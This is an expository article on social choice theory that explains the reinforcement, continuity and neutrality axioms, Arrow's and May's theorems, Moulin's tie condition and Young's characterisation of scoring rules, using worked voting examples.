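# Reinforcement, Continuity and Neutrality as Axioms of Social Choice

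## Voting rules and the three axioms

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn the votes or preferences of many people into one collective outcome. It took its modern form in the early 1950s, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship meets a short list of mild-looking conditions. Much of the work since has followed Arrow's method of writing down properties that a good rule might have, called axioms, and working out which rules have them.

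A voting rule satisfies *reinforcement* if any outcome that two separate groups would each choose is also the choice of the two groups together. It satisfies *continuity* if no small group can overturn the decision of a large enough one, and *neutrality* if it treats all the alternatives alike. Many familiar rules break at least one of these axioms. John Smith and Peyton Young showed between 1973 and 1975 that, when voters submit rankings and all voters count equally, the only rules that meet all three are those that award points for places in the ranking.

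### Profiles, winners and ties

Voters face a finite set of alternatives, such as candidates, bills or hospital sites. Each voter reports a strict ranking of them, from best to worst, and the list of all the rankings is a *profile*. The profile below has nineteen voters and three alternatives.

| Number of voters | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | a | b | b | c |
| Second | b | c | a | c | b |
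| Third | c | b | c | a | a |

*Plurality* elects the alternative with the most first places. That is *a*, with 7 against 6 each for *b* and *c*.

*Borda's rule*, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, uses the whole ranking. With $m$ alternatives, a first place earns $m-1$ points, a second place $m-2$, and so on down to 0 for the last. In the example, *b* wins with 21 points, ahead of *c* with 20 and *a* with 16.

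Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, preferred to compare alternatives two at a time. The *majority margin* of *x* over *y* is the number of voters who prefer *x* to *y* minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*, and a *Condorcet winner* has a positive margin over every other alternative. Ten of the nineteen voters prefer *c* to *a*, and ten prefer *c* to *b*, so *c* is the Condorcet winner and the third different winner from the same ballots. A Condorcet winner does not always exist. If three voters report *abc*, *bca* and *cab* (each written from best to worst), majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*.

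Plurality and Borda's rule are *simple scoring rules*. Such a rule has a fixed list of points $(s_1, \dots, s_m)$, gives an alternative $s_k$ points each time a voter ranks it in place $k$, and elects whichever alternatives have the highest total. Plurality uses $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and Borda's rule uses $(m-1, m-2, \dots, 0)$. Only the relative gaps between the points matter, so $(2,1,0)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ give the same rule.

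The kind of outcome varies too, and theorems about one kind do not automatically carry over to another.

- A *social choice function* returns a non-empty set of winners, with more than one in case of a tie. For plurality in the example this is $\{a\}$.
- A *social welfare function*, Arrow's kind of rule, returns a single collective ranking that may have ties inside it. If one ranks by first places, *a* comes first, with *b* and *c* level behind.
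- A *social preference function*, the usual format in work on combining rankings, such as *Consistent ranking*, returns a non-empty set of strict rankings. The tie between *b* and *c* now appears as two winning rankings, *abc* and *acb*.

In what follows $f$ is a social choice function unless the text says otherwise.

### Counting voters

The table shows how many voters submitted each ranking, but not who they were. That is enough information if the rule satisfies *anonymity*, meaning that the outcome depends only on how many voters cast each vote. Plurality is anonymous, while a rule that elects the favourite of the voter with the lowest registration number is not.

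Merlin (2003) explains in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* that anonymity lets us write a profile as a list of whole numbers, which count how many voters hold each of the $m!$ possible rankings of the $m$ alternatives. With three alternatives there are six rankings, and the example becomes $(3, 4, 2, 4, 0, 6)$ if the rankings are in alphabetical order. Profiles can then be added. If $R$ and $R'$ are the profiles of two disjoint electorates, $R + R'$ is the profile of the combined electorate, and $nR$ is the profile in which $n$ identical voters replace each original voter.

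*Homogeneity*, $f(nR) = f(R)$, is the condition that copying the whole electorate does not change the result. Plurality satisfies it because copying multiplies every total by the same number. A rule with a fixed threshold can violate it. Suppose an alternative needs 13 first places to win, and all alternatives tie if none reaches that number. The 19 voters then produce a three-way tie, but two copies of the same electorate elect *a* alone, with 14 first places against 12 for each of the others.

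### Reinforcement

For any two profiles $R$ and $R'$ of disjoint electorates, reinforcement is the condition

$$\text{if } f(R) \cap f(R') \neq \emptyset, \text{ then } f(R + R') = f(R) \cap f(R').$$

Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, motivates reinforcement with two districts that merge. The equation has two halves. The first requires that an alternative that wins in both districts also win in the union. The second requires that, if such an alternative exists, no alternative that lost in either district win in the union. The first half alone, $f(R) \cap f(R') \subseteq f(R + R')$, is called *population-consistency*. When the two districts have no winner in common, neither half restricts the outcome.

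Plurality satisfies reinforcement because a candidate's first places in the two districts are added together. If *x* has the most in both districts, it has the most in total, and any rival that trailed *x* in at least one district trails it overall. The same argument works for any list of points assigned to ranks. Homogeneity follows from reinforcement by setting $R' = R$, which gives $f(2R) = f(R)$, and repeating the step for more copies.

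Instant-runoff voting violates reinforcement. With three alternatives, it eliminates the one with the fewest first places and then holds a majority vote between the other two. An example with two districts of thirteen voters each shows the violation.

| | *abc* | *bac* | *cab* |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| South | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Together | 8 | 9 | 9 |

In the North, *b* is eliminated, its three voters move to *a*, and *a* beats *c* by 7 to 6. In the South, *c* is eliminated and *a* beats *b* by 7 to 6. In the union, *a* has the fewest first places and is eliminated first, and *b* then beats *c* by 17 to 9. So *b* wins the union even though *a* won both districts.

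A rule can also satisfy the first half of the axiom but violate the second. One example is the rule that elects every alternative ranked first by at least one voter. Under this rule, a single voter with *abc* elects *a*, and a separate electorate of two voters, with *abc* and *bac*, elects both *a* and *b*. All three voters together elect *a* and *b*, although *b* lost in the first electorate.

Reinforcement takes a different form for the other two kinds of rule. With a social preference function, $f(R)$ and $f(R')$ are sets of whole rankings, so the axiom applies only when the two electorates agree on an entire ranking. For a social welfare function, Merlin states the condition for each pair of alternatives. If one electorate ranks *x* above *y* and the other ranks *x* above or level with *y*, the union ranks *x* above *y*. If both rank them level, so does the union. A rule that satisfies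 reinforcement for rankings may violate it for winners, because two electorates can share a winner and disagree about everything below it.

### Continuity

Young's version concerns a clear victory. If $f(R) = \{x\}$, then for every other profile $R'$ there is a number of copies beyond which $f(nR + R') = \{x\}$. Myerson's version covers ties as well: for all $R$ and $R'$,

$$f(nR + R') \subseteq f(R) \quad \text{for all large enough } n.$$

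The fixed group $R'$ may settle a tie among the winners of $R$, but it cannot make any other alternative win. Young's version follows from Myerson's because the only non-empty subset of $\{x\}$ is $\{x\}$.

For plurality, any $n$ greater than the number $k of extra voters is large enough. A losing alternative trails by at least one first place in $R$, hence by at least $n$ in $nR$, and $k$ extra voters can close a gap of at most $k$. In the example, *b* wins if five of its supporters join the nineteen voters, but if they join six copies of the nineteen, *a* still wins by 42 to 41.

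The standard failure of continuity comes from tie-breaking. One example is plurality rule with ties on first places broken by the number of second places. If two voters have the rankings *abc* and *bca*, then *a* and *b* tie on first places, and *b* wins because it has a second place and *a* has none. If one more *abc* voter joins a million copies of this pair, *a* wins because it has one more first place than *b*, and it would win however many copies there were. Rules that use a second list of points, and perhaps a third, to break the ties left by the first are called *composite scoring rules*. Myerson uses a similar rule as an example of one that satisfies reinforcement and neutrality but not continuity.

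*Voting with Partial Orders* (Endriss and Fioravanti, 2024) describes continuity as protecting a large majority against a few dissenters. In the example, though, the two million voters are not a majority for *b* in the ordinary sense. They are split exactly in half on whom they rank first, and the extra voter tips the balance. Continuity therefore protects the result chosen by a large *electorate*, even if that result depended on a tie-break, and someone who wants majorities to prevail can still find composite rules harmless.

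### Neutrality

Let $\sigma$ be any renaming of the alternatives, and let $\sigma R$ be the profile obtained by applying $\sigma$ to every ballot. Neutrality is the condition $f(\sigma R) = \sigma f(R)$. Plurality satisfies this condition. For example, if we exchange the names *a* and *b* throughout the table of nineteen voters, *b* receives *a*'s seven first places and wins.

Rules that protect the status quo violate neutrality by design. Suppose that *a* is the existing constitution and that an amendment *b* passes only if at least two thirds of the voters prefer it. If three out of five voters prefer *b*, *a* stays. If the names are swapped, so that three voters prefer *a* and two prefer *b*, neutrality requires *b* to win, but *a* stays again. Many people think constitutions should work like this, so neutrality is better suited to choosing among candidates than to choosing between a law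 and its repeal.

Neutrality and anonymity together make ties unavoidable. If one voter prefers *a* to *b* and another prefers *b* to *a*, swapping *a* and *b* only changes which voter holds which preference, so under anonymity the profile is the same. The swap must therefore leave the outcome unchanged, and $\{a, b\}$ is the only outcome that meets this condition. This is why the theory uses sets of winners and leaves tie-breaking for later.

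### One axiom under several names

Reinforcement and continuity each go by several names. Young called reinforcement *consistency*, which is still common, and Merlin also records *separability* (Smith) and *elimination* (Ben and Kit Fine). Continuity is also called the *Archimedean* property and, in Myerson, *overwhelming majority*. The name "continuity" makes most sense for a version that Merlin gives for profiles with fractional numbers of voters. It requires that if *a* ranks at least as high as *b* at every profile in a convergent sequence, it also does so at the limit.

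The term "consistency" causes the most confusion because it has at least two meanings besides reinforcement. One is consistency across menus, which requires a winner to keep winning when the voters stay the same and some of the other alternatives become unavailable. Plurality satisfies reinforcement but fails this test on the nineteen voters, since *a* wins from the menu of three but loses to *b* by 12 to 7 when *c* is removed.

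The other meaning of "consistency" comes from the theory of fair division, where each person receives a share of something. If some people leave with their shares and the rule divides what is left among the others, each remaining person should get the same share as before. An election has one outcome for everybody and no individual shares, so this idea has little in common with reinforcement except the name.

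### Fixed and variable electorates

Arrow worked with a fixed set of voters. His best-known axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, concerns two profiles in which the same people report different rankings. If each voter's preference between *x* and *y* is the same in both profiles, the collective ranking of *x* and *y* should be the same too. Reinforcement, continuity and homogeneity relate electorates of different sizes, so they make sense only if the rule is defined for every size. In the usual set-up, which Endriss and Fioravanti also adopt, any finite group from an infinite set of potential voters may vote. Neutrality applies whether the set of voters is fixed or variable.

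Fixed-electorate axioms cannot tie a rule's behaviour at one electorate size to its behaviour at another. For example, a rule could use plurality when the number of voters is odd and Borda's rule when it is even. This hybrid satisfies any fixed-electorate axiom that plurality and Borda's rule both satisfy. Yet it elects *a* when three voters rank *abc* and two rank *bca*, but elects *b*, by 14 Borda points to 12, when each voter is duplicated. Homogeneity and reinforcement each rule out the hybrid.

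Adding profiles like vectors also lets proofs use linear algebra and geometry, as Merlin points out, where Arrow's setting calls for combinatorics. However, the axioms refer to elections that may never take place. A court of nine judges does not vote as a court of nine thousand, for example, so someone who cares only about the nine may see little reason to accept continuity.

### Characterisation theorems

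A *characterisation theorem* is a result of the form "a rule satisfies these axioms if and only if it belongs to this class". Proving that every rule in the class satisfies the axioms is usually a short check, like the one above for plurality and reinforcement. The converse is harder because the proof has to exclude every rule outside the class, including rules nobody has thought of. Merlin observes that even Arrow's result can be read as a characterisation of dictatorship.

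Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, collected more than forty characterization theorems. Reinforcement and neutrality appear in many of them, and the accompanying axioms determine whether the result is Borda's rule, plurality or another rule. The theorems are useful for comparing rules because two people who disagree about plurality and Borda's rule can look for the axiom they disagree about.

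A good theorem also has no redundant axioms. Its axioms are *independent* if, for each one, some rule violates it but satisfies all the others. With anonymity built into the notation, the following rules show that the three axioms here are independent.

- *Without reinforcement:* instant-runoff voting. At a tie for last place, follow up each possible elimination and count every winner reached that way. A small added group can then only decide between eliminations that were already possible, so continuity holds.
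- *Without continuity:* plurality with second places as the tie-break.
- *Without neutrality:* a count of first places in which one for *a* is worth 1 point, one for *b* is worth $\sqrt{2}$ and one for *c* is worth $\sqrt{3}$, adapted from an example of Myerson's. The totals still add up across electorates, so reinforcement and continuity survive.

If no rule can be found that violates one axiom while satisfying the others, that axiom may be redundant. Jeffrey Richelson included continuity in his 1978 characterisation of plurality, but Stephen Ching proved in 1996 that the remaining axioms were enough.

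## Arrow and May: independence and neutrality, 1950 to 1952

In 1950, Arrow derived neutrality partway through his proof from the conditions he imposed on voting rules, rather than assuming it. Two years later, Kenneth May made it an axiom.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, began with Condorcet's cycle of three majorities, where majority voting gives no ranking at all. Arrow asked whether some other rule could always produce one and still meet a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states them in what is now the standard form:

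- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule accepts every combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering:* the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Pareto principle:* if every voter prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* above *y*.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):* the collective ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
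- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no voter whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference, whatever the others report.

With more than two alternatives, no social welfare function satisfies all five.

Arrow's 1950 paper derived the Pareto principle from IIA and two other conditions instead of assuming it. The first condition is that if *x* is above *y* in the social ranking, it stays there when *x* moves up on the ballots. The second is that at least one profile gives a social ranking with *x* above *y*. If *x* moves to the top of every ballot in such a profile, it stays above *y* in the social ranking. By IIA, the social ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how voters rank those two, so *x* is above *y* whenever everyone prefers it to *y*.

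IIA is the condition that excludes most familiar rules. Arrow illustrated this with a points count for three voters, two of whom report *xyzw* and one *zwxy*. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places, *x* beats *z* by 10 points to 8. If *y*, which every voter ranks below *x*, is removed and the remaining places score 3, 2 and 1, *x* and *z* tie on 7.

This example removes an alternative, whereas IIA concerns the same people casting different ballots over the same alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a long dispute over whether Arrow confused the two. Points counts also violate IIA itself. If the first two voters switch to *xzyw* and the third to *zwyx*, no voter has changed their ranking of *x* against *z*, yet *z* now leads *x* by 10 to 9.

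### The proof, and the neutrality inside it

The usual modern proof uses *decisive* groups of voters. A group is decisive for *x* over *y* if *x* ends up above *y* whenever all its members prefer *x* to *y*, whatever the other voters report. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) splits the argument into two lemmas, "field expansion" and "group contraction". Both have short proofs if every ballot is a strict ranking.

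**Field expansion.** Suppose that society ranks *a* above *b* whenever all members of a group *G* prefer *a* to *b* and everyone else prefers *b* to *a*. Then *G* is decisive over every pair.

To see this, let *c* be a third alternative. The members of *G* report *abc*. Everyone else puts *b* above both *a* and *c*, and ranks those two in either order. *G* gets its way on *a* and *b*, so the outcome puts *a* above *b*. Everybody prefers *b* to *c*, so by the Pareto principle the outcome puts *b* above *c*. Since the outcome is a ranking, it also puts *a* above *c*. By IIA this can depend only on who prefers *a* to *c*. All the members of *G* do, and the others could rank the two either way, so *G* is decisive for *a* over *c*.

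A similar profile replaces the other member of the pair. The members of *G* report *cab*, and everyone else puts both *b* and *c* above *a*. The social ranking puts *c* above *a* by the Pareto principle and *a* above *b* because *G* is decisive for *a* over *b*, so *G* is also decisive for *c* over *b*. Repeating these two steps shows that *G* is decisive for every ordered pair. For instance, *a* over *b* leads to *a* over *c*, then *b* over *c*, then *b* over *a*.

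**Group contraction.** By the Pareto principle, all the voters together are decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two members, split it into two parts $G_1$ and $G_2$, and arrange the electorate in a Condorcet cycle:

| | $G_1$ | $G_2$ | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | c | b |
| Second | b | a | c |
| Third | c | b | a |

The two parts together put *a* above *b*. If *a* is also above *c*, then $G_1$ has prevailed on that pair against all the other voters, and by field expansion it is decisive over every pair. If *a* is not above *c*, then *c* is at least level with *a* and therefore above *b*, so $G_2$ has prevailed on *c* over *b* against all the others and is decisive. Either way a smaller group is decisive, so repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

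*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents the same argument using *ultrafilters*. An ultrafilter formalizes the idea of a "large" set, with exactly one of any group and its complement counting as large. The decisive groups form an ultrafilter, and in a finite electorate every ultrafilter contains a group of one voter.

Field expansion is the more surprising half, because IIA alone does not link different pairs of alternatives. It only compares the *same* pair at two profiles. A rule could decide *a* against *b* by simple majority and *b* against *c* by a two-thirds majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as freedom to "shift gears" from one pair to the next. Such a rule also satisfies the Pareto principle, but it produces a cycle at some profiles. If every outcome must be a ranking, a group strong enough to decide one pair is strong enough to decide them all.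 The rule must therefore treat all pairs alike, so neutrality follows without being assumed.

This step is central to several later proofs. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (2014) states it as a separate theorem, "Local Neutrality". *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) argues by contradiction. If a rule treated two pairs differently, one could construct a profile on three alternatives whose outcome is a cycle.

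Ubeda (2003) gives the sharpest result, in *Neutrality in arrow and other impossibility theorems*. For a rule that satisfies IIA and does not always rank all alternatives as tied, neutrality is equivalent to satisfying either the Pareto principle or its exact reverse. It is also equivalent to what Ubeda calls effective dictatorship. Neutrality is therefore a strong assumption to add to IIA, since it makes any such rule close to dictatorial.

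The derived neutrality can fail where voters are indifferent. For example, a rule that follows voter 1's strict preferences and otherwise uses alphabetical order satisfies IIA and the Pareto principle, but renaming the alternatives changes the outcome when voter 1 is indifferent. *Anonymity and neutrality in Arrow's Theorem* notes that such rules exist and therefore treats neutrality as a stronger condition than independence. When voters report utilities instead of rankings, a similar argument derives neutrality from IIA, but it need not lead to dictatorship.

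### What Arrow left open

Arrow's theorem excludes every acceptable rule, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. For example, plurality and Borda's rule both violate IIA, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other. In a 1975 passage that Merlin quotes, Young complained that Arrow's result explains a good deal about what is impossible but "leaves open the problem of defining what can be done".

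The obvious response is to give up one of the conditions. Arrow himself suggested restricting the domain, and Duncan Black had shown in 1948 that this can work. Majority voting never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd, the alternatives lie on a line, such as from left to right, and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point.

Relaxing the social ordering condition helps less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Allan Gibbard proved that if only strict collective preferences have to be transitive, the result is an oligarchy instead of a dictator. An oligarchy is a group that decides when it is unanimous and in which every member has a veto. The remaining condition is IIA, which Eric Maskin later weakened so that the collective ranking of *x* and *y* may also depend on how many alternatives each voter places between them. *Good election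 rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) uses this weaker condition.

May studied the case of two alternatives, which Arrow's theorem does not cover. With only two alternatives, there are no irrelevant ones and cycles are impossible, so IIA and transitivity hold automatically.

### May's theorem

May (1952) settled this case in five pages in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. The notation here follows Hansen's (2009) slides on the paper, *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*.

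Voter $i$ reports $D_i = 1$ for *x*, $D_i = -1$ for *y*, or $D_i = 0$ for indifference. The rule $f$ turns these reports into 1 (*x* wins), $-1$ (*y* wins) or 0 (a tie). May imposed three conditions on it:

- *Anonymity:* permuting the reports among the voters does not change the outcome.
- *Neutrality:* $f(-D_1, \dots, -D_n) = -f(D_1, \dots, D_n)$. If every voter switches sides, so does the outcome.
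- *Positive responsiveness:* if *x* wins or ties, and then one voter moves towards *x* while the others stay put, *x* wins outright.

The theorem is that simple majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all three.

One can easily check that majority rule satisfies May's conditions. For the converse, let $p$ be the number of voters for *x* and $q$ the number for *y*. Anonymity implies that the outcome depends only on $p$ and $q$.

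1. *If $p = q$, the outcome is a tie.* When every voter switches sides, the numbers stay the same, so the outcome must stay the same. By neutrality the outcome must also be reversed. Only a tie equals its own reverse.
2. *If $p > q$, then x wins.* Suppose first that $p = q + 1$, and let one supporter of *x* become indifferent. The numbers are now equal and the outcome is a tie. When that voter returns to *x*, positive responsiveness makes *x* the winner. The same step takes a lead of one vote to a lead of two, then three, and so on.
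3. *If $p < q$, then y wins.* Switch every voter's side and apply step 2 and neutrality.

The proof uses indifferent voters, but the result also holds without them. Suppose that no voter is indifferent, that $n$ is odd, and that *x* fails to win when it leads by one vote. Then, by neutrality, *x* at least ties when it is one vote behind. If one voter switches from *y* to *x*, *x* leads by one vote and wins by positive responsiveness, which contradicts the assumption.

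Each axiom excludes rules that the other two allow. Hansen gives one such rule for each axiom, and all three rules give a different result from majority rule when *x* leads by three votes to two.

| Axiom dropped | A rule that becomes possible | Result at 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | The first voter's vote counts twice | A tie, if the first voter is for *y* |
| Neutrality | *x* needs more than twice as many votes as *y* | *y* wins |
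| Positive responsiveness | Only a unanimous vote decides, and anything else is a tie | A tie |

Without neutrality, if nobody abstains, anonymity and positive responsiveness allow the outcome to change from *y* to *x* only once as the votes for *x* rise from 0 to $n$, with at most one tie at the changeover. The rules that satisfy both axioms are therefore the quota rules, under which *x* wins if it gets enough votes, and the quota can be any number. Adding neutrality fixes the quota at one half. Merlin notes that Peter Fishburn characterised the wider family of qualified majorities in 1973.

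Weakening anonymity allows a different family of rules. In *Equitable Voting Rules* (2021), Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues require only that every voter have the same role. For example, equal-sized counties might each elect a representative by majority, and the representatives then vote. Among $n$ voters, a group of about $2\sqrt{n}$ can be large enough to decide the election under such a rule, but a group smaller than $\sqrt{n}$ never is.

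May thought that the theorem applied to more than two alternatives, because one could build the group's choice from its preferences over pairs. Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive. If the group prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, the pairwise choices do not determine its choice from all three. Arrow added that with more than two alternatives, plurality and rank-order counts also satisfy May's conditions, and that a complete description of the rules that satisfy them "does not appear to be easy".

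### When there must be one winner

Majority rule returns a tie when two alternatives receive equal numbers of votes, as when two voters have opposite preferences, and May's axioms require this. It follows, as Manning (2025) states in *A tour of social choice theory*, that no rule for two alternatives and an even number of voters can be anonymous, neutral and responsive without allowing ties.

With more alternatives, the answer depends on both the number of voters $n$ and the number of alternatives $m$. The economist Hervé Moulin published the exact condition in 1983. An anonymous and neutral rule that always elects a single winner exists if and only if $m$ is not a sum of divisors of $n$ greater than 1, with repetition allowed. With six voters, for example, no such rule exists for any $m \geq 2$, since every such $m$ is a sum of twos and threes.

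Moulin left the proof as an exercise with hints. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) gives a proof that uses the symmetries of a profile, which are the renamings of the alternatives that leave the number of voters with each ranking unchanged. A single winner must keep its name under every symmetry, since otherwise neutrality would require a second winner.

Suppose that a profile has $k$ symmetries, including the trivial one that renames nothing. Every other renaming changes every strict ranking, so the symmetries group the ballots into blocks of $k$, and $k$ divides $n$. They also group the alternatives into classes, where two alternatives share a class if some symmetry takes one to the other. By a standard fact of group theory, the size of each class divides $k$, and hence $n$. If no alternative forms a class of its own, then $m$ is a sum of divisors of $n$ greater than 1,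 and no alternative can win.

Conversely, suppose that $m$ is such a sum. We divide the alternatives into groups of those sizes and rotate each group by one place. Starting from any ranking, we apply this rotation repeatedly until the ranking returns, then copy the resulting ballots equally often until there are $n$ of them. The rotation is a symmetry of this profile and moves every alternative. If $m$ is not such a sum, every profile has an alternative that all the profile's symmetries leave in place. The rule can elect that alternative and, whenever the alternatives are renamed, elect it under its new name.

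The alternative that stays in place may be one that every voter ranks last. With two voters and three alternatives, Moulin's condition holds because 3 is not a sum of twos. If one voter reports *abc* and the other *bac*, exchanging *a* and *b* leaves the profile unchanged, so the only possible single winner is *c*, which both voters rank last.

*Pareto-efficient* rules never elect an alternative if everyone prefers some other one, and for them Moulin's condition is much stricter. As Bubboloni and Gori (2013), in *Anonymous, neutral and reversal symmetric majority rules*, state it in their own notation, it amounts to

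$$\gcd(n, m!) = 1,$$

which means that no prime number up to $m$ divides the number of voters. For three alternatives, 5, 7, 11 and 13 voters are possible, but 9 are not. For ten alternatives, the smallest possible committee with more than one member has eleven.

To see why, suppose that a prime $p \leq m$ divides $n$. Split the voters into $p$ equal blocks, rotate $p$ alternatives through the top places from block to block, and put the others below them on every ballot. None of the top $p$ can be the only winner, and none of the others is efficient, because every voter ranks all of the top $p$ above them. If no prime $p \leq m$ divides $n$, every profile has only the trivial symmetry, because the number of symmetries divides both $n$ and $m!$. The rule can then elect any efficient alternative.

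Bubboloni and Gori proved that the same condition decides whether an anonymous and neutral rule can always return a strict ranking of all the alternatives, and that it remains sufficient if reversing every ballot must also reverse the outcome. Since the condition fails for most committees, *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) weakens both axioms, so that voters may be interchangeable only within subcommittees and alternatives only within classes. The necessary condition is then that no prime up to the size of the largest class divides the size of every subcommittee. A committee with a chair meets this condition because the chair is a subcommittee of one. For example, four voters cannot choose among three candidates anonymously, neutrally and efficiently, but they can choose neutrally and efficiently if one of them has a casting vote.

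Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, extends the symmetry argument to chess tournaments, sports leagues and other contests. If two tied competitors have interchangeable records, no rule can separate them without outside information such as a random draw or an alphabetical list. Feys also proves that every reasonable strict tie-breaking rule consists of a part common to all such rules, which groups competitors whose records do not distinguish them, and an arbitrary part that completes the order.

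### When is neutrality fair?

In an election between people, the case for neutrality is strong. A rule that gives the incumbent a head start, or favours names early in the alphabet, is unfair to the other candidates. A non-neutral rule can also be unfair to voters. Under the two-thirds rule in the table, 34 opponents of a change defeat 66 supporters. The rule is anonymous, because it does not matter *who* the 34 are, but one opponent's vote counts as much as two supporters' votes.

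People often want a voting rule to favour one alternative. A jury that convicts only by a unanimous vote is biased towards acquittal because punishing an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one. Supermajority rules for constitutions protect people who have made plans under the existing law, and they stop narrow majorities from changing it back and forth. These arguments depend on a real difference between the alternatives, so they don't justify a default that exists only because of how somebody worded the question. If a treaty is up for renewal, "shall we stay?" and "shall we leave?" give opposite results under a two-thirds rule whenever neither side has two thirds.

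Simple majority rule does not entirely avoid the problem in practice. In many assemblies a tied motion fails, which gives the status quo an advantage of one vote. May's theorem allows a tie as an outcome, and the bias arises when the assembly's rules break it.

A deeper objection is that neutrality prevents a rule from considering anything except the ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Peter, who is very rich, and Paul, who is very poor. Paul favors a transfer from Peter to himself, and Peter opposes it. If Paul were the rich one and Peter the poor one, they would have the same preferences about the same transfer. With IIA, neutrality requires the same verdict in both cases, so a society that approves of taking from the rich to give to the poor must also approve of taking from the poor to give to the rich. Most people would say that the two cases differ in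 a way that the preferences do not show.

IIA alone does not have this consequence, since it allows a rule to treat different pairs differently. But if the rule must also satisfy the Pareto principle and return a ranking for every possible profile, field expansion rules out such differences. Someone who wants a rule to depend on wealth, rights or need, as well as on what voters report, therefore has a reason to reject Arrow's combination of conditions even before the proof shows that they imply a dictator.

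## Smith and Young: from reinforcement to scoring rules, 1973 to 1975

Arrow and May both kept the set of voters fixed. John Smith dropped this assumption in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (Econometrica, 1973). He asked for a procedure that works for electorates of every size, which makes it possible to require that if each of two groups of voters ranks *x* above *y*, the two groups combined do too. Smith proved that the only anonymous and neutral rules that meet this requirement are those that award points for places in the ranking, apart from some freedom in breaking ties.

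Smith's result concerns collective rankings. A year later, Young (1974) proved a similar theorem in *A Note on Preference Aggregation*, which is four pages long compared with fifteen for Smith's paper. Merlin prefers Young's proof as shorter and clearer, but it uses several lemmas from another of Young's papers, *Social Choice Scoring Functions*. Young wrote that paper first, but it was not published until 1975. It contains the version of the theorem for winners rather than rankings.

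The economist Ben Fine and the philosopher Kit Fine also published on the subject in 1974. In the table of results that Chebotarev and Shamis compiled, theirs is the only one of these early papers in which voters can report ties. Their axioms also lead to scoring rules, and to ordinary scoring rules once they add continuity.

Young presented reinforcement as an extension of the Pareto principle from individuals to groups, replacing single voters with the parts of a divided electorate. In Smith's setting, the condition on groups implies the Pareto principle if a lone voter's ranking always becomes the collective ranking. As the other voters are added one at a time, any preference that all the voters share remains in the collective ranking.

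The analogy is weaker when the groups are divided internally. In the instant-runoff example, *a* won by beating *c* in the North and *b* in the South. Reinforcement requires *a* to win the combined vote because it won in both districts, but a supporter of runoffs can reply that the districts agreed on little besides the winner.

### The two parts of Young's theorem

Let $f$ be an anonymous and neutral social choice function that is defined for every finite electorate. Young's theorem of 1975 has two parts:

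- $f$ satisfies reinforcement if and only if it is a composite scoring rule.
- $f$ satisfies reinforcement and continuity if and only if it is a simple scoring rule.

A simple scoring rule is a composite scoring rule with a single list of points. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) gives an example with two lists, the rule that elects the plurality winners with the highest Borda score.

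Smith described the same rules in terms of *infinitesimal* points. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point and a second place is worth $\varepsilon$, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary fraction. No number of second places then adds up to one first place, but second places break ties in first places. Pivato (2011), in *Variable-population voting rules*, later generalized this idea to scores in any system of quantities that one can add, subtract and order.

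With $m$ alternatives, $m-1$ lists are always enough. For three alternatives, for example, the numbers of first and second places determine the number of third places, so a third list could never break a tie left by the first two.

The theorem needs an unlimited supply of potential voters, as *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* points out. Suppose that at most two people can ever vote. A lone voter gets their favourite, and two voters get their shared favourite if they have one and otherwise a tie among all the alternatives. This rule is anonymous and neutral, and it satisfies reinforcement because the axiom applies only when separate groups have a choice in common, which two voters with different favourites do not. But it is not a scoring rule. If the voters' rankings are *abc* and *bca*, then *a* gets a first and a third place and *b* gets a first and a second, so a tie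 requires second and third places to score the same. Since *c* gets a second and a third, the three-way tie also requires first places to score no more than the others, and then a lone voter's favourite could not win outright.

Researchers still use Young's theorem. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses it to prove that the voting rule that maximises expected social welfare is a scoring rule, which reduces the search among all possible rules to a search for one list of $m$ numbers. So many similar theorems now exist for other kinds of ballot that Endriss and Fioravanti call their own addition "ultimately not unexpected".

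### A picture of reinforcement

The $m!$ numbers that describe a profile are the coordinates of a point in $m!$-dimensional space. Copying an electorate moves its point farther along the same ray from the origin and, by homogeneity, leaves the outcome unchanged.

By reinforcement, the sum of any two profiles at which *a* wins, alone or in a tie, is another such profile. These profiles therefore form a *convex cone*, a region that consists of whole rays from the origin and contains the line segment between any two of its points.

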